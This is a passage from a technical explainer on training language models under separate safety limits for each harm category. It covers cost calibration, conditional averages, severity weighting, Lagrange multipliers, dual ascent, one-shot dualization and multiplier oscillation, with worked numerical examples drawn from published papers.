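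With the rest of Safe RLHF unchanged, the new cost model raised the share of responses that human reviewers judged safe from 64.0% to 75.3%. Also replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty raised it to 93.6%. The prompts came from the group's own dataset, which may favour their model. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that a plain classifier worked worse as a cost than their combined loss. The two experiments used different data and base models, so they don't settle whether comparisons help.

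Each category's cost function needs training data that includes safe examples using that category's typical vocabulary. Otherwise, a self-harm cost function could react to the word "suicide" and penalize a response that directs someone to a crisis line.

### What a cost of zero means

The same limit of zero on two categories is equally strict only if both costs put the boundary between safe and harmful at zero. If annotators would mark a response as harmful with probability $p$, the average of the label term in the loss is lowest when $\sigma(c) = p$, or equivalently when

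$$c = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This quantity is called the log-odds. A probability of 0.05 gives a cost of −2.9, 0.5 gives 0, and 0.9 gives +2.2. The formula also converts a classifier's probability into a cost on the Safe RLHF scale. If a developer wants category $k$ to have its boundary at some other probability $\tau_k$, subtracting a constant moves it to zero:

$$c_k = \log \frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log \frac{\tau_k}{1-\tau_k}$$

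A score of 0.3 becomes a cost of −0.85 with $\tau_k = 0.5$ and +1.35 with $\tau_k = 0.1$. Saglam and Kalogerias stopped adjusting a prompt once its highest score fell below 0.1. They used this value for all 13 categories, although the service's own thresholds may differ between categories. A developer could estimate those thresholds by sending many responses and noting the scores at which flags begin to appear.

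Training choices can accidentally move the zero point. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on every positive self-harm example by 20 so that the model doesn't ignore a rare harm. This adds $\log 20$, or about 3, to every self-harm cost. A cost of zero then corresponds to a 5% probability of self-harm, compared with 50% in an unweighted category. The developer can correct this by subtracting $\log 20$ from every self-harm cost after training.

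To check calibration, developers can group held-out responses by predicted probability of harm. About 20% of the responses with a predicted probability near 20% should be harmful. This has to hold in each category, because a good overall result could hide self-harm scores that are too low and violence scores that are too high.

Different graders can give very different results for the same responses. Mu and colleagues used three automatic tools to judge responses to 790 unsafe prompts. For a model trained with rule-based rewards, the three estimates of the share of safe responses were within a percentage point of one another. For a model trained only for helpfulness, the share was 69.3% according to their rule-based grader, 73.7% according to a moderation model and 85.7% according to Llama Guard 2, a safety filter from Meta. A developer who changes graders therefore has to set the thresholds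 again.

Even with the right zero point, averaging log-odds can be misleading. Suppose four responses have costs of −8 and a fifth has a cost of +4. Their mean is −5.6, well below a limit of 0. The corresponding probabilities average 0.197, which correctly reflects that about one response in five is harmful. Using probabilities as costs turns the threshold into a permitted rate of harm, such as 1%, with the same meaning in every category. This rate limit doesn't protect against a few very bad responses, which limits on the tail of the cost distribution are meant to prevent.

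Neither scale measures how serious a harm is when the training data contains only yes-or-no labels. An unmistakable but mild insult would get a higher cost than a response that might help someone build a weapon. Comparisons between two harmful responses carry some information about seriousness, which may be why the combined loss worked better for Dai and colleagues.

### Which prompts enter the average

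Dai and colleagues averaged the cost over all their training prompts, including some that had nothing to do with safety. For a single category, such an average can hide a violation, as the earlier self-harm example showed. In symbols, this overall mean is

$$J_k^{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[c_k(x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. The alternative is a conditional mean, which covers only the set $X_k$ of prompts where harm $k$ is a realistic risk:

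$$J_k^{\text{cond}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[c_k(x,y) \,\big|\, x \in X_k\big]$$

Suppose 1% of prompts concern self-harm and the cost is a probability of harm. The policy gives harmful answers to 60% of these prompts, and the cost model correctly scores them at an average of 0.6. On all other prompts, its average score is 0.001, purely through error. The overall mean is $0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.007$, which meets a limit of 1%. The conditional mean over self-harm prompts is 0.6, which is far above the limit.

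Making the overall limit stricter would not be a good substitute. A conditional limit of 5% corresponds to an overall limit of 0.05%, because self-harm prompts make up 1% of the total. But the errors on unrelated prompts already contribute about 0.1%, so the policy would break the limit even if it answered every self-harm prompt safely.

Rare categories also need deliberate sampling. A random batch of 64 prompts has only a 47% chance of containing a self-harm prompt, so more than half of the batches would give no estimate of the conditional mean. Drawing extra self-harm prompts solves this without changing the conditional mean, although it would change the overall mean. Mu and colleagues found that this kind of adjustment also improved the style of gentle refusals without making the other safety measures worse. They increased the number of prompts that call for such refusals, mostly about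 self-harm, from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to roughly the same number.

Conditional means depend on sorting the prompts correctly, and harmful requests can look innocent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, another OpenAI paper, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. If a prompt classifier made the same distinction, the harmful answer would be left out of the weapons average. A looser limit on the overall mean, alongside the conditional one, would give some protection against harms in unexpected places.

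### Sum, maximum or separate limits

A developer with $K$ costs can still combine them into one number for each response. Adding log-odds lets low costs offset a high one, as with the weighted sums described earlier. Adding probabilities avoids negative terms, but 14 categories with a 5% probability each add up to 0.7, not far below the 1 that a single certain violation contributes.

Taking the maximum of the costs prevents a low cost in one category from offsetting a high cost in another within the same response, because the response can pass only if every category does. Saglam and Kalogerias used the maximum of the 13 moderation scores for this reason. The slope of the maximum changes abruptly wherever a different category becomes the highest, which can cause problems for gradient-based methods. Saglam and Kalogerias describe a smooth alternative, an average that weights each score $s_k$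 in proportion to $e^{\beta s_k}$ and is close to the maximum when $\beta$ is large. They didn't need it, because the same category stayed highest throughout the optimization of each prompt.

But taking the maximum still lets low costs on some prompts offset high costs on others. In the earlier example with violence, privacy and self-harm prompts, suppose each response's highest cost is the one for its prompt's category. The mean of the maxima is then still −2.0, so the policy meets a limit of 0. Separate limits would reveal the violation and which category needs more weight.

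The maximum can also make over-refusal worse. If each of 14 classifiers wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent, about 13% of harmless responses will be flagged by at least one classifier. Separate limits use the same imperfect classifiers, but the developer can set each threshold to allow for that classifier's error rate.

### Weighting severity or limiting each level

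A developer faces the same choice with severity levels, between adding harms up and limiting each level separately. Suppose the developer gives minor, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 10 and 100, and allows a weighted total of up to 1,000 per 10,000 responses. The counts before and after further training might be as follows.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
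| Before | 300 | 40 | 2 | 900 |
| After | 50 | 40 | 5 | 950 |
| Separate limits | 400 | 50 | 2 | |

The policy meets the weighted limit both times because the fall in minor harms offsets the rise in severe harms, which more than doubled. Under separate limits, the later policy fails because it exceeds the limit of two severe harms.

A much larger weight on severe harms would have a similar effect here. If a severe harm counted for 1,000, eliminating every minor and moderate harm in the first row would lower the total by only 700 points, which isn't enough to offset another severe one. But a single response wrongly graded as severe would then count as much as 1,000 minor harms. Grading errors also affect separate limits. A grader that mislabels 0.1% of responses as severe would flag about ten in 10,000 even if there were no severe harms, so its labels couldn't be used to enforce a limit of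 two.

Separate limits for each severity level work better if each limit also covers the more severe levels. Suppose a policy starts with 50 moderate and two severe harms, and training reduces the severe ones to moderate. The policy is now safer, but it has 52 moderate harms and exceeds a limit of 50 on that level. It would meet a limit of 52 on harms that are moderate or worse both before and after training. Limits on all three levels in each of the 19 PKU-SafeRLHF categories would require 57 multipliers.

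Some models learn severity directly. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model on examples ordered by how badly they violate written guidelines. The model was better calibrated than the comparison models. It also identified the safer of two examples more often, and most of that gain came from the added severity data. The test pairs were produced in largely the same way as the training pairs, so the result shows that a model can learn such an ordering, but not that the model would apply it well to other kinds of data.

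OpenAI's safe-completion training, the subject of the paper by Yuan and colleagues, puts severity into the reward. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own written policy. One grader scores how well the response follows that policy, from 0 for a severe or clear violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline cases. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, with credit for safe alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is the product of the two:

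$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. But a mild violation with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ gets 0.63, more than a fully safe response with $h = 0.5$. The product therefore discourages harm in proportion to its severity without limiting how often any level of harm occurs.

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model rate the harm of unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. The ratings combined the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, and they didn't give the model OpenAI's content policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions.

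That comparison covers only unsafe responses, and the serious share of these can fall without any reduction in serious harm. If a model gave 100 unsafe answers, 43 of them serious, adding about 190 trivial violations would lower the serious share to 15%. Here, though, GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses overall on these prompts, so serious ones fell by at least two-thirds as a share of all its responses. Safe completions may account for only part of the improvement, because the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

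Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. On prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were again less severe than those of the model trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated responses to 2,000 prompts, mainly about illicit behaviour, and gave the safe-completion model the lowest safety rating a third less often. The safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour when responses were scored only as safe or unsafe. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to less severe failures.

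## Training against several limits with one multiplier each

Once each harm category has a cost function and a threshold, training has to find the highest-reward policy that meets every limit. Safe RLHF handles one limit by adjusting one Lagrange multiplier, and the same method works for $K$ limits with $K$ multipliers. The mathematics is standard convex optimization and applies whatever the costs measure. But the language model experiments described below use only one or two constraints, and none sets a limit for an individual harm category.

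### The price of a limit

Write $J_k(\pi)$ for the average of $c_k$ over the prompts that limit $k$ covers. The Lagrangian adds every limit to the objective with its own multiplier:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Each point by which a category's average cost exceeds its threshold lowers $L$ by $\lambda_k$.

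We can think of the multipliers as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then makes $L$ as low as possible. If the policy breaks any limit, the opponent can raise that limit's multiplier without bound and push $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy meets every limit, the opponent sets the multiplier to zero wherever the cost is below its threshold, which leaves the original objective. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best one that meets all the limits.

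The problem is easier to solve in the opposite order, by choosing the multipliers first and then fitting the policy to them. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that both orders give the same answer if at least one policy keeps all $K$ costs strictly below their thresholds at once. A policy that refuses every risky request would usually meet this condition, unless the limits conflict.

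At the solution, the policy maximizes $L$ for the chosen multipliers, every limit holds, and no multiplier is negative. One further condition, called complementary slackness, links the multipliers to the limits:

$$\lambda_k^\star \big(J_k(\pi^\star) - d_k\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every } k$$

A limit can have a positive multiplier only if it is binding, meaning that the best policy's cost exactly equals the threshold. If the best policy has a violence cost of −3 and the threshold is 0, the violence multiplier must be zero, and the limit has no effect on the policy.

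The size of the multiplier is the price of the limit. Let $P(d_1, \dots, d_K)$ be the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach under the given thresholds. Where the derivative exists,

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial d_k} = \lambda_k^\star$$

If the self-harm multiplier is 0.9, raising the self-harm threshold by 0.1 would increase the reward minus the KL penalty by about 0.09 points.

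For example, suppose the only prompt asks about self-harm methods, and the reference policy produces each of two responses with probability 1/2.

| Response | Reward | Self-harm cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 2 | +4 |
| Supportive reply with a crisis line | 1 | −4 |

With $\beta = 0.5$ and no limit, the best policy gives the detailed answer 88% of the time, and its mean cost is about +3.0. A limit of 0 on the mean cost allows the detailed answer at most 50% of the time. The objective is then 1.5, and the multiplier is 0.125, the value at which both responses have the same combined score $r - \lambda c$. Raising the limit to 0.8 allows the detailed answer 60% of the time and adds 0.09 to the objective. This is slightly less than the multiplier times the change in the limit, $0.125 \times 0.8 = 0.1$, because the gain from each further increase shrinks as the limit rises. With a limit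 of 4, the multiplier is zero because the unconstrained policy already meets the limit.

A high multiplier thus indicates that enforcing a limit reduces helpfulness a lot, which doesn't necessarily mean the harm is serious. The multiplier's size also depends on the units of the cost. If a developer multiplied the self-harm cost and its threshold by ten, the multiplier would fall to a tenth of its value and the best policy would stay the same. Comparing multipliers between categories only makes sense if the costs share a scale.

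### One training step

The optimal multipliers are unknown at the start, so training searches for them while it improves the policy. With $K$ limits, a step of the Safe RLHF method becomes:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the $K$ cost functions.
3. Compute the combined score $r - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$ and update the policy to raise its average, less the KL penalty.
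4. Average each cost over the prompts that its limit covers, and use the result $\hat{J}_k$ to update the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_k - d_k)\big)$$

This update is dual ascent, and $\eta$ is its step size. If a batch contains no prompts for a category, that category's multiplier can stay unchanged or be updated using a running average of earlier batches.

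When a limit covers only some prompts, its cost counts as zero in the combined score on all the others. Strictly, the Lagrangian also divides the cost by the share of prompts covered, so the cost for a limit that covers 10% of prompts would be multiplied by ten. A developer can leave out this division without changing the best policy, because the final multiplier will then be ten times as large.

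The policy update depends on how the costs of responses to the same prompt compare, so adding a constant to every cost doesn't change its direction. The multiplier update depends on the average cost, so the same constant could make a violated limit appear satisfied. Dai and colleagues' cost loss includes comparisons, which inform the policy update, and safety labels, which set the zero point that the multiplier update needs. They note that without the labels and the multiplier updates, the method reduces to using a fixed weight.

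Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a zero point by limiting the change from the reference policy. Their constraint requires the average cost to fall by at least a margin $b_k$:

$$J_k(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - J_k(\pi) \ge b_k$$

Any offset in the cost cancels, even if it differs between prompts, so a cost model trained only on comparisons would be enough. But to choose a sensible margin, a developer still has to know how harmful the reference policy is. For example, if the self-harm cost starts at +4, an improvement of 3 points still leaves it at +1.

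The earlier three-category example shows how separate multipliers behave. The mean costs are −3 for violence, −2 for privacy and +4 for self-harm, and all limits are 0. Suppose every multiplier starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the policy changes so slowly that the costs stay the same for three updates. The last row shows a single multiplier applied to the overall mean cost of −2.0.

| Multiplier | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
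|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Single, on the overall mean | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

After one update, the self-harm multiplier has risen to 0.9. The single multiplier has fallen to 0.3, which weakens the penalty on self-harm, the category that violates its limit.

In the previous example, the supportive reply's combined score is $8\lambda - 1$ points higher than the detailed answer's, assuming that both methods give these responses the same costs. The difference is 3 points at the start. After two updates, it grows to 9.4 points with separate multipliers, but with the single multiplier the supportive reply falls 0.2 points behind, so training would now favour the detailed answer.

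Without the cut-off at zero, the violence multiplier would be −0.1 after two updates, and the combined score would reward violent responses because the category was well below its limit. Huang and colleagues point out that the constrained preference method of Liu and colleagues omits this cut-off, so it may not solve the intended problem.

A multiplier of zero removes the penalty for that category. If violent responses earn more reward, the violence cost can then rise from −3 until it passes 0 and the multiplier becomes positive again. When harmful responses earn more reward, training will tend to push the cost up to the threshold, so a developer who wants a safety margin has to set a stricter threshold. The delay between a rising cost and a rising multiplier can also make both oscillate.

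### The best policy for given multipliers

Because of the KL penalty, the best policy for any fixed set of multipliers has an exact formula. Let $s(x,y) = r(x,y) - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k(x,y)$ be the combined score, and define

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{s(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

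The factor $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $s = \beta \log(\pi_\lambda / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda\big)$$

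The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy. Its formula is the same as for the reward alone, with the combined score in place of the reward.

Each category contributes its own factor, $e^{-\lambda_k c_k / \beta}$, to a response's probability. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, a self-harm multiplier of 0.3 divides the odds of the detailed answer by about 120, while a multiplier of 0.9 divides them by about 1.8 million. A strong reward advantage can therefore outweigh the penalty under one multiplier but not under another that looks only moderately higher.

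Putting the best policy back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, the highest value of $L$ for each set of multipliers:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \sum_k \lambda_k d_k$$

The optimal multipliers are the non-negative values that minimize $D$. This is manageable because $D$ is convex. For a fixed policy, $L$ is linear in the multipliers, so with one multiplier its graph is a straight line. Each policy has its own line, and $D$ equals the highest line's value at every point. The upper edge of a set of lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The same argument works for several multipliers, with planes in place of lines.

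In the two-response example with a limit of 0, $D$ is 1.72 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.5 at $\lambda = 0.125$ and 1.72 again at $\lambda = 0.25$. The minimum of 1.5 equals the best objective value under the limit, as the theory guarantees.

The slope of the dual function explains where the multiplier update comes from:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial \lambda_k} = d_k - J_k(\pi_\lambda)$$

If a category's cost is above its threshold, $D$ falls as the multiplier rises. A step downhill therefore raises the multiplier in proportion to the excess, exactly as in the training step. (The name dual ascent comes from textbooks that begin with a minimization problem. For a maximization problem like this one, the same rule goes downhill, and some papers call it dual descent.)

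The slope is defined for a policy that has fully adapted to the current multipliers, but in practice Safe RLHF makes only a small policy update before changing the multiplier again. Huang and colleagues argue that the resulting slopes are inaccurate and can lead to poor convergence.

The second derivatives show how the limits interact:

$$\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial \lambda_j\, \partial \lambda_k} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda}\big(c_j(x,y),\, c_k(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

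Here the covariance measures whether two costs rise and fall together among responses to the same prompt. If responses that reveal private information also tend to contain threats, raising the privacy multiplier lowers both the privacy cost and the violence cost, but it would raise the violence cost if responses that protect privacy tended to be more violent. Separate multipliers give a developer one control per category, but each control can also affect the other categories.

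The formula also gives another proof of convexity, because a covariance matrix can't produce negative curvature. Huang and colleagues use it to derive a condition under which the optimal multipliers are unique. The condition fails if some weighted sum of the costs is the same for every response to a given prompt. For example, if two categories had identical costs, only the sum of their multipliers would affect the policy, so training could split that sum between them in any way.

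### Fitting the multipliers before training

The dual function contains an average over the reference policy's responses, which a developer can sample before training. Huang and colleagues use this to avoid alternating between policy and multiplier updates. In their method, one-shot dualization, the developer first finds the multipliers, then trains the language model once with those values fixed.

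The first stage starts by sampling many responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scoring them for reward and for each cost. For any trial multipliers, the method gives the responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

The weighted average of $c_k$ estimates the cost the best policy for these multipliers would have. The method raises the multiplier if the estimate is above the threshold and lowers it if the estimate is below, but never below zero. It repeats this until the multipliers settle.

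In the two-response example, a trial multiplier of 0.25 gives the detailed answer a weight of 0.12 and the supportive reply a weight of 0.88. The estimated mean cost is −3.0, below the limit of 0, so the multiplier should fall. This calculation uses only stored scores and doesn't require further training of the language model.

The second stage is ordinary preference training on the combined score. Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. They create synthetic preferences by choosing the winner of each pair at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability given by the two responses' combined scores.

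The search has only one unknown per limit, so even 14 categories would be a small problem for an optimizer. The developer can also reuse the scored responses for different thresholds and values of $\beta$, and so could estimate how much each limit would reduce the reward before choosing one. That isn't practical when every change requires another training run. Scoring the responses would take more computation than the search. The group sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scoring them all would take about 1.8 million evaluations with 14 separate cost models, compared with 128,000 for a shared network with 14 outputs.

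Although the theory covers any number of constraints, the experiments used only one. Huang and colleagues started from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF and treated Safe RLHF's reward and cost models as ground truth. They set eight margins, from −1.4 to 5.4 points of safety improvement. The improvements predicted from the stored scores were close to those of the trained models, which nearly met their limits. In evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo, the trained models were also safer at any given level of helpfulness than the other models compared, including the first-round Safe RLHF model. The group postponed tests with several constraints until suitable datasets became available.

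The number of responses sampled per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large margins, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier came out too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because reweighting can only use responses that the reference policy has already produced. If 1% of its responses to a prompt are safe, 128 samples will contain no safe response 28% of the time. No multiplier can bring the estimated cost for that prompt below the lowest cost in the sample, so the search raises the multiplier to get larger reductions on other prompts. This would be a particular problem for a category in which the reference policy almost always gives harmful answers.

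The method also depends on the accuracy of the learned costs. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the typical error in cost model $k$'s estimate of the difference between two of the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy's true improvement in category $k$ falls short of the required margin by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1 + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}\,\right)\varepsilon_k$$

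Only the category's own cost error appears in this bound, so a poor privacy model doesn't directly weaken the guarantee for self-harm. But the factor multiplying this error grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. It is 1.4 if the policy hasn't moved and about 7.8 if training concentrates all the probability on 1% of the reference policy's responses. A cost model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses may therefore offer little assurance about the trained policy's responses.

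Huang and colleagues also describe a version for developers who have preference data but no reward or cost models. It trains one language model for helpfulness and one for each safety property with DPO, then uses the probabilities these models assign to responses as scores. Handling 14 harm categories this way would require 15 extra language models. This version performed slightly worse in their single-constraint tests, and they attribute this mainly to inaccurate scores from the extra models.

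### Adjusting the multipliers to the trained model

One-shot dualization predicts costs for the ideal policy $\pi_\lambda$. A trained language model may not match this policy, because a network with a fixed number of weights can't represent every policy and training may not find the best weights. The model's costs can then exceed their limits even if the multipliers are correct for the ideal policy.

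Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* by measuring the trained model's costs and correcting the multipliers. Some of them also worked on one-shot dualization, whose multipliers they use as a starting point. In each iteration, the method trains the model with DPO on the current combined score, samples new responses from it, and updates every multiplier by dual ascent, keeping it at or above zero. The model gets far more training between multiplier updates than in Safe RLHF. In the main experiment, each iteration was one pass through the training data followed by 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. Four iterations took about six hours on eight GPUs, roughly two and a half hours more than one-shot training, mostly because the extra responses had to be generated and scored.

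Zhang and colleagues' theory uses a parametrization gap, $\nu$, to measure how closely the network can approximate any policy. They assume that for every policy, some setting of the network's weights produces a policy close to it in two ways. The absolute differences between the two policies' response probabilities add up to at most $\nu$ for any prompt, and their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most $\nu$.

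Let $M$ be the largest absolute value that the reward or any cost's distance from its limit can take. The minimum of the network's own dual function, at multipliers $\lambda$, is then lower than the best objective value for an unrestricted policy by at most

$$\Big(M + \beta + M \sum_k \lambda_k\Big)\,\nu$$

A similar bound limits the error in the other direction. The formula includes the sum of the multipliers, so the guarantee weakens as more limits bind or as their multipliers grow.

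The guarantee for individual limits is looser. The trained policy's costs, and its reward less the KL penalty, can differ from the optimal values by up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\nu}$. Reducing $\nu$ from 0.04 to 0.01 would cut the bound on the objective value to a quarter, but the bound on each cost only to a half. Nobody can calculate these bounds for a real language model, because $\nu$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be small for large networks, which can approximate a wide range of functions. Even if good weights exist, training may not find them. Another theorem adds terms for incomplete training and the size of the multiplier steps. It applies to the best multipliers reached during the run, which may not be the last ones.

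The argument for repeated measurement over one-shot training depends on the experiments, because the theory doesn't show that it is better. One-shot training has its own $\sqrt{\nu}$ bounds, and unlike the bounds for the iterative method, these don't get worse when the dual function is nearly flat around its minimum.

The main experiment again used a single safety constraint on Alpaca-7B, with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Zhang and colleagues set seven minimum improvements in the average safety score, which is the negative of the cost.

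| Required improvement | One-shot | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 11.4 |

The iterative method met every requirement except a required improvement of 4, while one-shot training met only the two strictest. The iterative method also gained more helpfulness at every setting. But at a required improvement of 9, it overshot by 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 for one-shot training, and so lost some helpfulness unnecessarily. The iterative method's published helpfulness and safety scores at 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places. They may describe the same model, or one row may be a copying error.

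The one-shot results are much worse than those Huang and colleagues reported with the same starting model and cost model. Differences in the training set-up could explain this, but good multipliers alone evidently don't ensure that the trained model meets its limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two constraints at once. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-7B on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, then trained it to be more helpful while requiring minimum improvements in harmlessness and humour. They tried 14 combinations of requirements, including the following.

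| Required harmlessness / humour | Achieved harmlessness / humour | Gain in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 / 1.20 | 0.18 / 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.60 |

The paper describes the constraints as generally satisfied, but the trained model missed one or both requirements in at least six of the 14 combinations. Most of the shortfalls were below 0.1, but the model that had to improve humour by 1.2 reached only 0.94 and also missed its harmlessness requirement. Even the model that had to improve both scores by only 0.2 fell short. These runs had only three iterations, which may have left the multipliers too little time to adjust.

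Helpfulness fell faster as the limits tightened. Raising both requirements from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered helpfulness by 0.21 points, or about 1.1 per point of tightening. Raising them from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered it by another 0.80, or 1.6 per point, which eliminated the gain in helpfulness. These figures leave out the KL penalty, so they are only a rough check on the theory, but the change is in the predicted direction.

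This experiment shows that two multipliers can steer a language model towards two separate targets with moderate accuracy. It doesn't test separate harm categories, because one score covers every kind of harm and the other measures humour, which isn't a harm. Both scores apply to every prompt, so each multiplier update can use the whole sample, which an update for a rare category such as self-harm could not do.

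## Keeping many multipliers stable

In practice, a multiplier adjusted by dual ascent often fails to settle. The model keeps giving harmful answers if the multiplier stays too low, and refuses harmless requests if it climbs too high. A run that swings between the two can end with either problem. Zhang and colleagues say that methods which update the policy and the multipliers together often fail to converge, which is one reason they trained the policy for much longer between multiplier updates. With a limit for each harm category, all $K$ multipliers have to settle at the same time. Researchers have tested several remedies on driving, arithmetic and general harmlessness, but not on separate harm categories.

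### Why multipliers swing

The earlier self-harm prompt with two responses shows the problem even when every measurement is exact. As before, the detailed answer costs +4, the supportive reply costs −4 and $\beta = 0.5$. Under a limit of 0, the right multiplier is 0.125, which gives each response half the time. Let $u$ be the log-odds of the detailed answer and $J$ the mean cost. Suppose training starts from the reference policy with a multiplier of zero, and each step makes these two updates from the same batch:

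$$u \leftarrow u + 0.5\,(1 - 8\lambda - 0.5u), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + 0.05\,J)$$

In the policy update, 1 is the detailed answer's lead in reward, $8\lambda$ is its extra penalty, and $0.5u$ comes from the KL penalty.

| Updates made | Multiplier | Share of detailed answers | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 72% | +1.8 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 37% | −1.1 |
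| 8 | 0.15 | 21% | −2.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 39% | −0.9 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 71% | +1.7 |

After three updates the multiplier is almost exactly right, but the policy hasn't adjusted to it yet. The cost is still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches 0.30. The policy then becomes much safer than it needs to be, the multiplier drops back to zero, and the detailed answers return. The cycle takes about ten updates and doesn't die out.

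A smaller step would prevent this. Close to the solution, the swings shrink only if the multiplier's step size is below $\beta/16$, or about 0.03. The KL penalty damps the swings, so weakening it to $\beta = 0.1$ would lower this limit to about 0.006, and without it no step size would work.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the undamped case with a standard example. One player changes $x$ to raise $x^\top A y$ while the other changes $y$ to lower it, both with gradient steps of size $\alpha$. Each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly one player's choice affects the other's. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the distance grows by 0.5% a step and is twelve times as large after 500 steps. In constrained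 alignment, the KL penalty damps changes to the policy, but nothing similar damps changes to the multipliers.

Sampling noise adds to the swings. Each response in the example has a cost of +4 or −4, so the average of six responses is typically off by about 1.6. With a step size of 0.05, chance alone moves the multiplier by about 0.08 per update, a large change when the correct value is 0.125. With 600 responses, the random movement would be about 0.008. A category that appears in only a few prompts per batch therefore needs a smaller step or a running average over many batches. Both make the multiplier react more slowly, and a running average also adds delay, the original cause of the swings.

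More constraints make tuning harder. Common and rare categories may need different step sizes, and a swing in one multiplier can cause a swing in another when their costs are correlated.

### A good average and a bad final model

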